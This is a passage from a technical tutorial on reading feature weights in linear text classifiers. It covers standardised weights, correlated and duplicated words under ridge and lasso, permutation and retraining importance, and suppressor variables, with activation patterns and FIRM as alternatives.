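| boring | −1.8 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| superb | +2.4 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| film | +0.2 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

If review length has a standard deviation of 150 words, the length feature scores 0.002 × 150 = 0.30 and ranks between "boring" and "superb", whether length is measured in words or in thousands of words.

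The standardised weight measures the typical size of a feature's contribution relative to the average document, calculated as the root mean square of wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ). The mean absolute contribution summarises the same values but ranks "film" (0.096) above "superb" (0.048). The standardised weight ranks "superb" higher because squaring gives more influence to the few reviews in which "superb" makes a large contribution.

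Weights still need this correction when all features share a range, because the features' standard deviations can differ. "Superb" and "good" both lie between 0 and 1, but the standard deviation of "good" is more than four times as large. *Viewpoint and Topic Modeling of Current Events* (2016), which used an SVM to separate Palestinian from Israeli viewpoints, treated the size of a weight as a measure of how informative the feature was, on the grounds that all features lay between 0 and 1.

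The correction can change the top of a ranking completely. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* predicts the logarithm of wages from data on 534 people, with almost no penalty. The largest coefficient is −0.117, for not belonging to a union, while a year of work experience has only 0.035. But experience has a standard deviation of about 12 years, compared with about 0.4 for union membership. The standardised weights are therefore roughly 0.43 and 0.05, and the top three features become experience, age and education. (Age and experience are strongly correlated, so their individual coefficients are unstable.)

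Rousseeuw extends the idea to features that belong together. For example, a loan's purpose has ten categories, whose contributions can be added into one term before taking the standard deviation. The same approach works for groups of words. If a hundred independent words each have a weight of +0.03 and appear in 30% of reviews, each has a standardised weight of 0.014, but the standard deviation of their summed contributions is 0.14, which is larger than the standardised weight of "film".

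Standardised weights correct for units, but they do not undo the penalty's effect on training. In the ridge example, the feature's standardised weight is still a hundred times larger for c = 10 than for c = 0.1, because training produced two different models. Friedman and Popescu leave their rules unscaled during training and apply the standard deviation afterwards. *BRP-GABLE* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure of importance for a related method, but divides every rule by its standard deviation before fitting the lasso, which makes a rare rule more likely to keep a nonzero weight.

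### The costs of standardising

Full standardisation subtracts the mean from each feature, which turns nearly every zero into a non-zero number. For 10,000 short texts with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the program would store a billion values instead of at most ten million. scikit-learn's documentation says that centring sparse data is rarely sensible, but that scaling it without centring can be. Omitting the centring loses little if the classifier has a bias term that the penalty does not affect, because centring then changes only the bias, not the weights.

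Standardising causes a more serious problem with rare words. A word found in one of 10,000 documents has a standard deviation of 0.01, so dividing by it turns a value of 1 into 100. The penalty then barely constrains the word's weight, and the classifier can use the word to fit the label of the one document that contains it. The idf factor for the same word is more moderate, at about 9.5. For a word found in 99% of documents, the idf factor stays close to 1, while standardising multiplies the word's values by ten.

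One protection is to exclude the rarest features. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse logistic regression and other models to DNA and RNA sequences. It standardises the features for the regression and reports each coefficient in log-odds per standard deviation. Before testing which features are reliable, it removes any 0/1 feature present in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of sequences. In text, a 1% threshold would remove most of the vocabulary, so a much lower one is usually necessary.

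Standardised weights also depend on the documents used to calculate the standard deviations. If "superb" occurred in 10% of reviews on another website, its standardised weight there would be 0.72 and it would rank first, even with the same classifier. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes software that can use this dependence to rank features for a chosen part of the data, by replacing the overall standard deviations with those of that part. A published ranking of standardised weights therefore means little unless readers know which documents the standard deviations came from.

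The comparison between words and numerical features is partly a matter of convention. Reviews commonly differ in length by one standard deviation, but no review can contain 0.1 of the word "superb". *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman and colleagues, 2009) therefore keeps a difference of one unit for binary inputs and scales the others to a standard deviation of 0.5, so that one unit equals two standard deviations. The length feature then gets 0.6, behind "superb" at 2.4, "boring" at 1.8 and "good" at 0.9. Larsson and Wallin adopt the same convention, but recommend basing the choice on knowledge of the data where possible.

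### Choosing between raw and standardised weights

Raw weights show how changing a document affects its score. Adding "superb" to a review raises the invented classifier's score by 2.4, however rare the word is. Raw weights also keep their natural units, but the units have to be read correctly. In the wage example, the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so the coefficient of 0.055 for education means that each extra year of education raises the predicted wage by about 13%, although scikit-learn describes the coefficient as dollars per hour.

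Raw weights are also better for finding faults that affect few documents, such as the news-reliability classifier's reliance on outlet names. A misleading name with a raw weight of 5 that appears in 0.1% of reviews would have a standardised weight of only 0.16, below that of "superb".

Standardised weights suit questions about a collection, such as which words account for most of the variation in its scores when words occur independently. They are also safer when features have different units, or when comparing a classifier trained on counts with one trained on tf-idf values. Neither ranking can show whether a word ranks low only because the penalty shrank its weight. Testing this requires retraining with a different scaling or a weaker penalty and checking whether the word's rank changes.

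## What happens to the weights of words that occur together?

If two words always occur together, the training documents determine only the sum of their weights. How training divides that sum between them, and therefore where each word ranks, depends on the penalty and sometimes on the algorithm.

### Two words with one effect

Suppose that "san" and "francisco" never occur apart in a collection of reviews and that together they raise the score by 2. A third word, "charming", occurs independently of them and has a weight of 1.5. With a penalty too small to shrink the weights noticeably, training can produce any of these classifiers, which give every review in the collection the same score:

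| Penalty | san | francisco | charming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Lasso, one solution | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Lasso, another solution | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The ridge penalty adds up the squared weights. An equal split gives a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while putting the whole effect on one word gives 2² = 4, so ridge divides the effect equally. Both words then rank below "charming", although their combined effect is larger. The lasso penalty adds up the absolute weights, which total 2 for every split without a negative weight, so the algorithm determines which split results. Someone who sees weights of 2 and 0 could easily conclude that "francisco" is irrelevant.

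*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves both results for linear regression. The results also hold for logistic regression and the SVM, because identical features affect the loss only through the sum of their weights.

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced, uses both penalties at once:

λ₁ Σ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σ wⱼ²

The absolute-value penalty can still set the weights of useless words to zero, while the squared penalty gives equal weights to words with identical feature values. Strongly correlated words therefore tend to enter or leave the classifier together, which Zou and Hastie call the grouping effect. For two standardised features whose weights have the same sign, they prove that the weights differ by at most a constant times √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the features. The square root is 0.45 for a correlation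 of 0.9, 0.14 for 0.99 and 0 for identical features.

The elastic net also removes a limit on the lasso, which can select at most as many features as there are training documents. But it does not correct the ranking in the example. "San" and "francisco" both appear in the list with weights of 1 and still rank below "charming".

Larger groups have smaller individual weights. In the ridge example with one feature, where Sxy, Sxx and λ all equal 10, adding identical copies of the feature has this effect:

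| Identical features | Weight of each | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The group's total weight grows because the squares of many small weights add up to less than the square of one large weight. The group therefore has more influence on the score, but each member ranks lower. In *Classification with correlated features*, Toloşi and Lengauer (2011) found in simulations of genomic data that features in larger correlated groups received smaller weights. This bias affected several penalised linear classifiers and also random forests, which combine many decision trees.

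### Overlapping words and phrases

Adding word pairs to a bag of words creates correlated features, since a review that contains "not good" must also contain "not" and "good". The classifier adds up all three weights, so the pair's weight is a correction, equal to the effect of the whole phrase minus the effects of its words. The invented weights below show how misleading the pair's weight can be when read alone.

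| Phrase | Weights of the separate words | Weight of the pair | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | −0.8 and +1.5 | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| not bad | −0.8 and −2.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| very good | +0.5 and +1.5 | −0.2 | +1.8 |

The effect of a phrase on the score is the sum of the weights of all the features it contains. "Not bad" has the largest positive weight of any feature, but the phrase barely raises the score. "Very good" raises the score more than "good" does, even though its own weight is negative. That weight is negative only because the separate weights of "very" and "good" would otherwise add slightly too much.

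Word pairs also produce exact duplicates. If "francisco" occurs only after "san", the features "francisco" and "san francisco" have the same value in every document. If "san" also occurs only before "francisco", all three features are identical, and ridge gives each a weight of 0.67. Adding word pairs therefore lowers the weight of "san" from 1 to 0.67, even though the reviews and the scores stay the same.

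### Why the weights are unstable

Words that sometimes occur apart do have weights that the data determine, but the data may determine them poorly. For least-squares regression without a penalty, the variance of a weight, given the feature values and with standardised features, is

Var(ŵⱼ) = (σ² / n) × 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome, n is the number of documents, and Rⱼ² is the share of feature j's variance that the other features can predict. Statisticians call the last factor the variance inflation factor. With two features of correlation r, it is 1 / (1 − r²). A correlation of 0.5 multiplies the variance by only 1.3, but a correlation of 0.95 multiplies it by 10.3 and the standard error by 3.2. Estimating the weight as precisely as with uncorrelated features would then take about ten times as many documents. A factor above 10 is severe by a common rule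 of thumb.

This formula often doesn't apply to text. When there are more features than documents, the other features can usually predict any one feature perfectly within the training set, so the factor is infinite. Least squares then has infinitely many solutions, and the penalty selects one.

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, explain the instability with a model of two standardised features. If R₁ and R₂ are the features' own correlations with the outcome, the weights satisfy

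w₁ + w₂ = (R₁ + R₂) / (1 + r)

w₁ − w₂ = (R₁ − R₂) / (1 − r)

When r is close to 1, the second formula divides by a number close to zero, so a small difference between R₁ and R₂ becomes a large difference between the weights. For example, if r = 0.95, R₁ = 0.50 and R₂ = 0.45, the weights are 0.74 and −0.26, although both features have nearly the same positive correlation with the outcome. If another sample gave R₁ = 0.45 and R₂ = 0.50, the weights would swap, but their sum would stay at 0.49.

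The numbers 1 + r and 1 − r are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much the data vary along particular combinations of features. When two features are strongly correlated, their sum varies a lot but their difference hardly varies. Few documents therefore provide evidence about the difference between the weights, and changing that difference has little effect on the error. With many features, the combinations with the smallest eigenvalues likewise have the least certain weights.

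Ridge replaces the denominators by 1 + r + α and 1 − r + α, where α is the strength of the penalty. In the two-feature example this gives:

| α | w₁ | w₂ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | −0.26 | 25.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | −0.17 | 25.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 24.5% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 20.7% |

Between the first and third rows, the second weight changes sign while the share of variance explained falls by about one percentage point. As α grows further, the weights become proportional to R₁ and R₂. The kind of importance the ranking reflects therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty. Under a weak penalty, the weights account for the other features, while a very strong penalty ranks each feature by its own association with the outcome.

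Sharma and colleagues observed these effects in physics data. One dataset used 81 features of 21,263 superconducting materials to predict the temperature below which each material superconducts. Another used 60 features to predict how far particles in a simulated liquid would move. They trained each model without a penalty on 500 resampled datasets, each with ten data points per feature. Across the 500 models, the standard deviation of many weights was at least as large as the average weight.

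With 200 data points per feature, the weights fluctuated much less, but similar features still had weights of opposite sign. For example, the weights of the mean and the geometric mean of a material's atomic masses had opposite signs, although the two features are strongly correlated and both correlate with the temperature in the same direction. The model explained 73.8% of the variance in the training data and 73.5% in the test data, so overfitting was not the cause. More data can therefore make a weight reproducible without making it easy to interpret. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights, although its variance inflation factor was around 10,000.

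A ridge penalty of α = 0.1 removed most of the fluctuation and alternating signs. Sharma and colleagues prove that ridge keeps a generalised version of the inflation factor below 1 / (4α), so α = 0.025 is enough to keep it under 10. But they warn that the weights can change considerably with α while the predictions stay about equally good, so test scores alone can't determine which α to use for interpretation. They recommend reducing the number of features and mention the lasso as one way to do it. However, the lasso's choice among nearly identical features is largely arbitrary.

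Most pairs of words are much less correlated than the physics features, which are dense measurements, many of them averages of the same quantity. The findings apply most directly to text features that are also strongly correlated, such as overlapping phrases, the parts of a name, or boilerplate like the "Posting" and "Host" lines in newsgroup headers.

### Shuffling a word or retraining without it

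If the weights are ambiguous, one can measure permutation importance by shuffling a word's values while keeping the classifier fixed, or leave-one-out importance by retraining the classifier without the word. Correlation between words affects the two measures very differently.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected increase in squared error on the training data from shuffling a feature's values is proportional to the feature's squared weight times its variance. Ranking features by permutation importance is therefore the same as ranking them by the size of their standardised weights.

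Retraining allows the other features to take over the work of the missing one. If the relations among the features are also linear, the increases in mean squared error are

shuffling: 2 × wⱼ² × Var(xⱼ)

retraining: wⱼ² × Var(xⱼ) × (1 − Rⱼ²)

The last factor is the reciprocal of the variance inflation factor. The next table gives the formulas' results for the three words, assuming that their features have equal variance, and expresses each result as a multiple of that variance. In the last column, "san" and "francisco" are shuffled or removed together.

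| Test | san | francisco | charming | san and francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, ridge weights (1 and 1) | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Shuffling, lasso weights (2 and 0) | 8 | 0 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Retraining | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 4 |

Retraining gives both words an importance of zero, regardless of how the penalty divided the weight between them. Deleting every word with zero importance would therefore remove both and lose the strongest effect in the classifier. Only the last column ranks the pair above "charming" in every row.

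Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, worked out both tests for features that share their variation equally. Each feature consists of its own random component plus Δ times the component of every other feature. Taking the square root of the increase in error, they obtain

shuffling: wⱼ × √(2 Var(xⱼ))

retraining: wⱼ × (1 − Δ) × √(1 + c)

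Here c is the fraction of a removed feature's weight that each remaining feature takes on. With three features, weights of 1 and Δ = 0.5, the correlation between features is 0.83. The retraining measure is then 0.60, down from 1 for independent features, and the shuffling measure is 1.73, up from 1.41. The shuffling measure rises only because the mixed features have larger variance, and standardising them would remove the increase.

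Bladen and colleagues conjectured a formula for c rather than deriving it, and it fitted closely in simulations with 3 to 12 features and 20 to 2,000 observations. The general retraining formula above leads to the same result without the conjecture. Bladen and colleagues also show that the retraining measure is proportional to the t-statistic, the weight divided by its standard error, so in ordinary regression a single fit gives the retraining ranking. For random forests, the formulas described the trends but were less accurate.

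Conditional shuffling can also imitate retraining while keeping the model fixed. It exchanges a feature's values only among cases with similar values of the other features. "San" would then move only between reviews that agree on "francisco", so nothing would change and its importance would be zero. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that for squared error, conditional shuffling and retraining estimate the same quantity, apart from a factor of two. Conditional shuffling is difficult to apply to text. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that when a feature is related to many others, the groups of similar cases must be broad to contain enough cases, and the shuffled data can again be unrealistic.

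### Does shuffling credit useless words?

Ordinary shuffling creates documents unlike any in the training set. If 5% of reviews contain "san francisco", shuffling "san" produces about 4.75% with "san" alone and another 4.75% with "francisco" alone. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) considers such methods flawed because the model has to extrapolate to these cases, and proposes restricted alternatives. *TRIP* (2025), which offers a statistical test for the problem, simulated data with two correlated features and found much higher importance with ordinary shuffling than with conditional shuffling. It attributes the difference to extrapolation inflating the scores from ordinary shuffling.

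A difference between the two scores is weak evidence of an error, at least for linear models. Even if every weight is correct, conditional shuffling scales the score down by the factor 1 − Rⱼ², because it discounts information that feature j shares with other features.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, defend ordinary shuffling against the criticism that it assigns importance to useless features. They define a feature as useless if it gives no information about the outcome once the other features are known. Under standard assumptions about the noise, the best possible predictor does not depend on such a feature, so shuffling it changes none of that predictor's outputs, however strongly the feature correlates with useful ones. A trained model approximates the best predictor, so the importance of a useless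 feature should approach zero as the training data grow. If it stays above zero, the problem is in the fitted model or its extrapolation, not in the quantity that shuffling is meant to estimate.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, which excludes pairs like "san" and "francisco". When a feature is an exact function of others, many predictors are equally good but differ in which word is important. The researchers suggest removing duplicates or choosing one feature to represent each group beforehand. They also caution that no significance test for shuffling is fully valid, and that a simple t-test gives too many false positives when correlations are high.

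A fitted model can give useless features more importance than useful ones, as an example in Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, shows. The outcome is the sum of two useful features plus noise, and three other features are useless. The useful features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.8 with each useless feature. In random forests trained on 1,000 cases, the useless features received higher importance, measured by how much each feature's splits improve the trees. Each useless feature correlates more strongly with the outcome than either useful feature does, because it is strongly correlated with both of them.

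A linear model can make the same mistake if the penalty is strong. Applying the ridge formula to these correlations, with unlimited data, gives:

| α | Weight of each useful feature | Weight of each useless feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Without a penalty, the useless features get no weight, and shuffling correctly gives them no importance. With α = 1, they rank first. Their shuffling scores would then correctly show that this model uses them, but it would be wrong to infer that they add information about the outcome. The defence of shuffling holds in this example because the problem lies in the fitted model. But practically all text classifiers use a penalty, so someone reading the scores cannot assume that it has not distorted the model's weights.

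### Which measure suits which purpose

Du and colleagues argue that the right way to treat shared information depends on the goal. Treating it as redundant, as retraining does, makes sense for choosing a small set of features or deciding whether another measurement is worth its cost. Dividing it among the features may be preferable for understanding which of them carry the information behind the predictions.

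Their own method does this by transforming the features into independent ones, measuring their importance, and distributing it back to the original features. For normally distributed features and a linear model, it gives the same result as an older formula that divides the explained variance among correlated features. If "san" and "francisco" were normally distributed and almost identical features in a linear model, each would get an importance of about 2, however training had split the weight between them. "Charming" would still rank first, with 2.25.

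Shapley values for the reduction in squared error also divide shared information, giving the pair 2 each, but they can credit a feature that the best predictor ignores. Reyero Lobo and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that depends on only one of two features with a correlation of 0.6. The other feature accounts for 36% of the explained variance on its own and adds nothing once the useful feature is known, so averaging over both orders gives it 18%. Whether that is a mistake depends on the question, since the feature does help when the useful one is unavailable.

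Verdinelli and Wasserman propose dividing the retraining importance by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, this leaves the squared weight. The division removes the discount for correlation but brings back the weight's instability.

### Checking a ranking

One can check how stable the weights are by drawing a new training set of the same size from the documents, with replacement, retraining the classifier, and repeating this a few hundred times. One can then report how much each word's weight varies, how often its sign changes, and how often the word ranks in the top 20.

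The results also help to find words that exchange weight. When two features have a correlation of 0.95, their least-squares weights have a correlation of about −0.95 across the samples, so one tends to rise when the other falls. Each weight has 3.2 times the standard error it would have if the features were uncorrelated. The sum of the two weights is more certain than it would be for uncorrelated features, with a standard error of 1.01 instead of 1.41 in the same units. A word with an unreliable rank can therefore belong to a group whose combined effect is well determined.

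Resampling cannot detect every problem. Ridge gives "san" and "francisco" equal weights in every sample, so both weights look stable at 1. The lasso may return the same arbitrary split each time if the algorithm always processes the words in the same order. It therefore helps to list each top-ranked word's strongest correlations with other features, including phrases that contain it, and to retrain with several penalties that predict about equally well.

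When words are strongly correlated, ranking them as groups is more reliable than ranking them individually. Rousseeuw's measure for a group is the standard deviation of its words' summed contributions. For "san" and "francisco", this equals 2 standard deviations of either feature whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 2 and 0, so the pair ranks above "charming", which has 1.5. Shuffling the group's values as a unit, or retraining without the whole group, gives the same order. In simulations, Toloşi and Lengauer corrected the bias against large groups by clustering correlated features before selecting among them. A phrase and its words form a natural group.

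A looser threshold for correlation produces larger groups, which can rank higher simply because they contain more words. A reader also cannot tell from a group's importance how the classifier would score a review that contains only some of the group's words. If "san" has a weight of 2 and "francisco" has a weight of 0, a review that mentions "san diego" gains 2 points, but if the weights are swapped it gains none. Finding out which weights are right requires labelled reviews in which the two words occur separately, because none of the original reviews contains "san" without "francisco".

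## Can a word have a large weight and yet say nothing about the class?

A word that is equally common in both classes can still have a large weight, because the classifier can use it to correct for noise in another word. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

### A word that cancels noise

Suppose a spam filter uses only the words "free" and "scanned", each recorded as present or absent. Half of all emails are spam. The word "free" appears in the body of 60% of spam emails and 10% of ordinary ones. A virus scanner also adds the footer "Scanned by our free tool" to half of the emails in each class. "Scanned" occurs nowhere else, so it is equally common in spam and ordinary emails.

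| Words in the email | Share that is spam | Log-odds of spam |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 31% | −0.81 |
| "free" only | 86% | +1.79 |
| both | 50% | 0 |

With unlimited data and no penalty, logistic regression reproduces these log-odds exactly. The bias is −0.81, the weight of "free" is +2.60 and the weight of "scanned" is −1.79. The weight of "scanned" is negative because "free" is good evidence of spam unless the footer could account for it. Half of the emails that contain "scanned" are spam, but someone who reads the ranking could easily conclude that the word is typical of ordinary mail.

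The word "scanned" has no marginal association with the class, but it has a conditional one, since it helps to predict the label once "free" is known. The classifier would therefore do worse without it. Its weight is stable, unlike the weights of nearly identical words, and collecting more emails would not change it.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical example. Suppose the normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes, but the disease is equally common in both. A model that knows a patient's sex can subtract the difference and diagnose the disease more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex has a large weight might wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

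### Haufe and colleagues' example

Brain researchers often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart, then read its weights as a map of the regions involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against this with an example of two normally distributed features. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and both classes have the covariance matrix

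Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The feature x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, so it carries no information about the class by itself. To see why the best classifier uses it anyway, consider the score x₁ + kx₂. The mean score is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, whatever the value of k. The variance of the score within each class is

1.02 − 0.60k + 0.15k²

This is smallest at k = 2, where it equals 0.42 instead of 1.02. The best weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to 2, and the feature without class information gets the larger weight. Using this feature lowers the error rate from 6.9% to 1.0%.

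Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, the usual correction for units, gives 1.81 for x₁ and 0.77 for x₂. The order is now right, but x₂ still appears to provide substantial information. Haufe and colleagues point out that, conversely, a feature that carries the class signal can have a weight of zero or the wrong sign, depending on the noise.

### Activation patterns

Weights describe how to combine the features into a score. Haufe and colleagues propose looking at the reverse relation, how strongly each feature reflects the score. They write each feature, measured from its mean, as a multiple of the score plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score:

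xⱼ = aⱼs + εⱼ

Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives Cov(xⱼ, s) = aⱼ Var(s). Since s = w·x, the covariances of all the features with the score are Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features over both classes together. The result is

a = Σₓw / Var(s)

The vector a is the activation pattern. Var(s) is the same for every feature, so it does not affect the ranking. In the example, the distance between the class means adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x₁, and with weights of 1 and 2 the calculation is

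Σₓw = (3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

The pattern correctly gives x₂ zero.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 words, Σₓ would have ten billion entries, but there is no need to compute it. One can score every document and then calculate the covariance of each word with the scores. For a word that occurs in a share p of the documents and has a 0/1 feature, this covariance is

p(1 − p) × (mean score with the word − mean score without it)

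Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 features arranged as an 8 × 8 image. A class signal affected two corners of the image, and a much stronger disturbance, unrelated to the class, affected one of those corners and a third one. They measured the correlation between each method's output and the true signal:

| Method | Correlation with the true signal |
|---|---|
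| Weights, logistic regression without a penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights with the L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights with the L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each feature with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each feature with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three classifiers gave large weights to the corner that contained only the disturbance. These weights were so consistent across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. The penalties helped, but an L1 classifier may need to keep a suppressor to predict well, so a short list of features is no safer to interpret in this respect.

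The covariance with the label did as well as the patterns without using a classifier at all. Haufe and colleagues explain why. Least-squares regression has the weights w = Σₓ⁻¹ Cov(x, y), so its pattern is

Σₓw = Σₓ Σₓ⁻¹ Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

For least squares, the activation pattern therefore ranks words by their individual covariance with the label, so training the classifier adds nothing to the ranking. This is not exactly true for logistic regression, the SVM or any classifier with a penalty.

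### The Feature Importance Ranking Measure

Zien and colleagues had earlier proposed a closely related measure, the Feature Importance Ranking Measure (FIRM), which applies to any classifier with a real-valued score. It starts from the expected score of a document in which feature j has the value t:

qⱼ(t) = E[s(x) | xⱼ = t]

The importance Qⱼ is the standard deviation of qⱼ(xⱼ) over the documents. If the expected score is the same for every value of the feature, the importance is zero. For a 0/1 feature, the definition reduces to

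Qⱼ = (qⱼ(1) − qⱼ(0)) × √(p(1 − p))

Zien and colleagues keep the sign of the difference, so the result also shows which class the word points to.

Normally distributed features and a linear score also lead to a simple formula. If the features have mean zero, the expected value of the whole vector x, given xⱼ = t, is t/Σⱼⱼ times column j of Σ. The expected score is therefore t(Σw)ⱼ/Σⱼⱼ plus the bias. Since t has a standard deviation of √Σⱼⱼ, the importance is (Σw)ⱼ/√Σⱼⱼ, or for all features together

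Q = D⁻¹Σw

D is the diagonal matrix of the features' standard deviations. For a linear score s, the same formula is exact for 0/1 features, whatever their correlations, because Cov(xⱼ, s) equals p(1 − p) times the difference in mean score between documents with xⱼ = 1 and those with xⱼ = 0, where p is the proportion of documents with xⱼ = 1.

FIRM is thus the covariance of each feature with the score, divided by the feature's standard deviation. For the spam filter, the measures are:

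| Measure | free | scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | +2.60 | −1.79 |
| Weight × standard deviation | +1.22 | −0.90 |
| Covariance with the score | +0.28 | −0.03 |
| FIRM | +0.60 | −0.05 |

In the last two rows, the value for "scanned" is close to zero, but not exactly zero, because this classifier is a logistic regression rather than a least-squares model.

Changing a feature's units multiplies its covariance with the score and its standard deviation by the same factor, so their ratio, FIRM, does not change. The activation pattern uses the covariance alone, so it does change, which matters when features have different units. It also ranks rare words lower than FIRM does. When words are independent, FIRM equals the standardised weight and ranks the words in the invented sentiment classifier in the order "good", "boring", "superb", "film". The covariances put "film" above "superb", with values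 of 0.19 for "good", 0.09 for "boring", 0.05 for "film" and 0.02 for "superb". These are exactly half of the words' mean absolute contributions measured from the average review.

Training can split weight arbitrarily between duplicated features, but the split hardly affects their importance under FIRM. For example, "san" and "francisco" always occur together and jointly add 2 to the score. Reviews that contain either word score 2 points higher on average, so FIRM gives each word an importance of 2 times its standard deviation, whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 2 and 0. Both words then rank above "charming", which has a weight of 1.5, if all three are equally common. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.95, FIRM gives importances of 2 and 1.9 when the weights are 2 and 0, and 1.95 each when the weights are 1 and 1.

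FIRM's disadvantage is that it also assigns importance to words that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose "san francisco" and "charming" each occur in 5% of reviews, and "bay" occurs in half of the "san francisco" reviews and nowhere else. Even if "bay" has a weight of zero, its FIRM value is 0.30, nearly as high as the 0.33 of "charming". This would mislead someone who wants to know which words to delete from the classifier. Zien and colleagues, however, consider it an advantage that FIRM can find features missing from the classifier, and demonstrate this with a string kernel.

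A penalty can even make a suppressor appear in the pattern. Applying ridge regression to Haufe and colleagues' two features, with λ as the penalty per document, gives these values for x₂ as a multiple of those for x₁:

| λ | Weight | Activation pattern | FIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| 1.35 | 0.2 | −0.08 | −0.39 |
| very large | 0 | −0.09 | −0.43 |

As the penalty grows, the classifier uses x₂ less and so removes less of the noise from x₁. The noise left in the score is correlated with x₂, so x₂ gains importance in the pattern even though the classifier uses it less. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise considering a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. Most text classifiers use a penalty, so a small non-zero pattern value for a word is weak evidence that the word is associated with the class.

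### Tests with known suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested explanation methods on the same kind of 8 × 8 image. They trained logistic regressions on 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, and counted a pixel as important only if it was associated with the class. They scored each method by AUC, here the probability that it ranks an important pixel above an unimportant one.

When the signal was strongest and the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, the activation pattern and FIRM came close to 1. LIME and permutation importance stayed at about 0.6, and SHAP did moderately well. Permutation importance rated the corner with only the disturbance above the corner with only the signal.

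However, the test favours the activation pattern, because the program that generated the images added a fixed pattern to each class and the activation pattern estimates exactly that pattern. The results show which methods find features associated with the class, but not that LIME or permutation importance misdescribed the classifier, which did use the disturbed pixels.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar two-feature problem. Permutation importance, LIME and SHAP all assign the suppressor some importance whenever its noise is correlated with the other feature's noise. The activation pattern and FIRM assign it none. If the noise in each feature has a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 0.8 times as large as the other feature's. Shuffling the suppressor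 then increases the squared error by a third as much as shuffling the informative feature.

This is consistent with the proof by Reyero Lobo and colleagues that shuffling gives useless features no importance when the predictor is the best possible, because a suppressor is not useless by their definition.

### Can preprocessing remove suppressors?

Since suppression depends on correlated features, one could try removing the correlations before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested five transformations designed to do this. The classifiers had to distinguish a T shape from an L shape on blurred backgrounds, in one linear and three non-linear versions of the task. Averaged over 16 explanation methods, the best three transformations raised explanation quality almost to the level reached on backgrounds without correlations.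 But the improvement varied between methods, and Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection.

Their analysis of the two-feature problem supports this, since four of the transformations left the suppressor with a non-zero weight. The exception was partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict. It was among the least effective methods on the images.

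In Haufe and colleagues' example, partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ + 2x₂, which is already the best score. The classifier can then give the other feature a weight of zero, but only because the first feature now includes the suppressor. In text, a feature labelled "free" would likewise become "free" minus some multiple of "scanned". With a large vocabulary, it could include thousands of other words, which would make its weight hard to interpret as the weight of a single word.

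### Does the classifier use the suppressor?

The main objection to activation patterns and FIRM is that a ranking of a classifier's features should describe the classifier, and the spam filter does use "scanned". If a spammer adds this word to an email that already contains "free", the estimated probability of spam falls from 86% to 50%. The weight of −1.79 correctly predicts this drop. Someone who saw only a pattern value near zero would miss this way to evade the filter.

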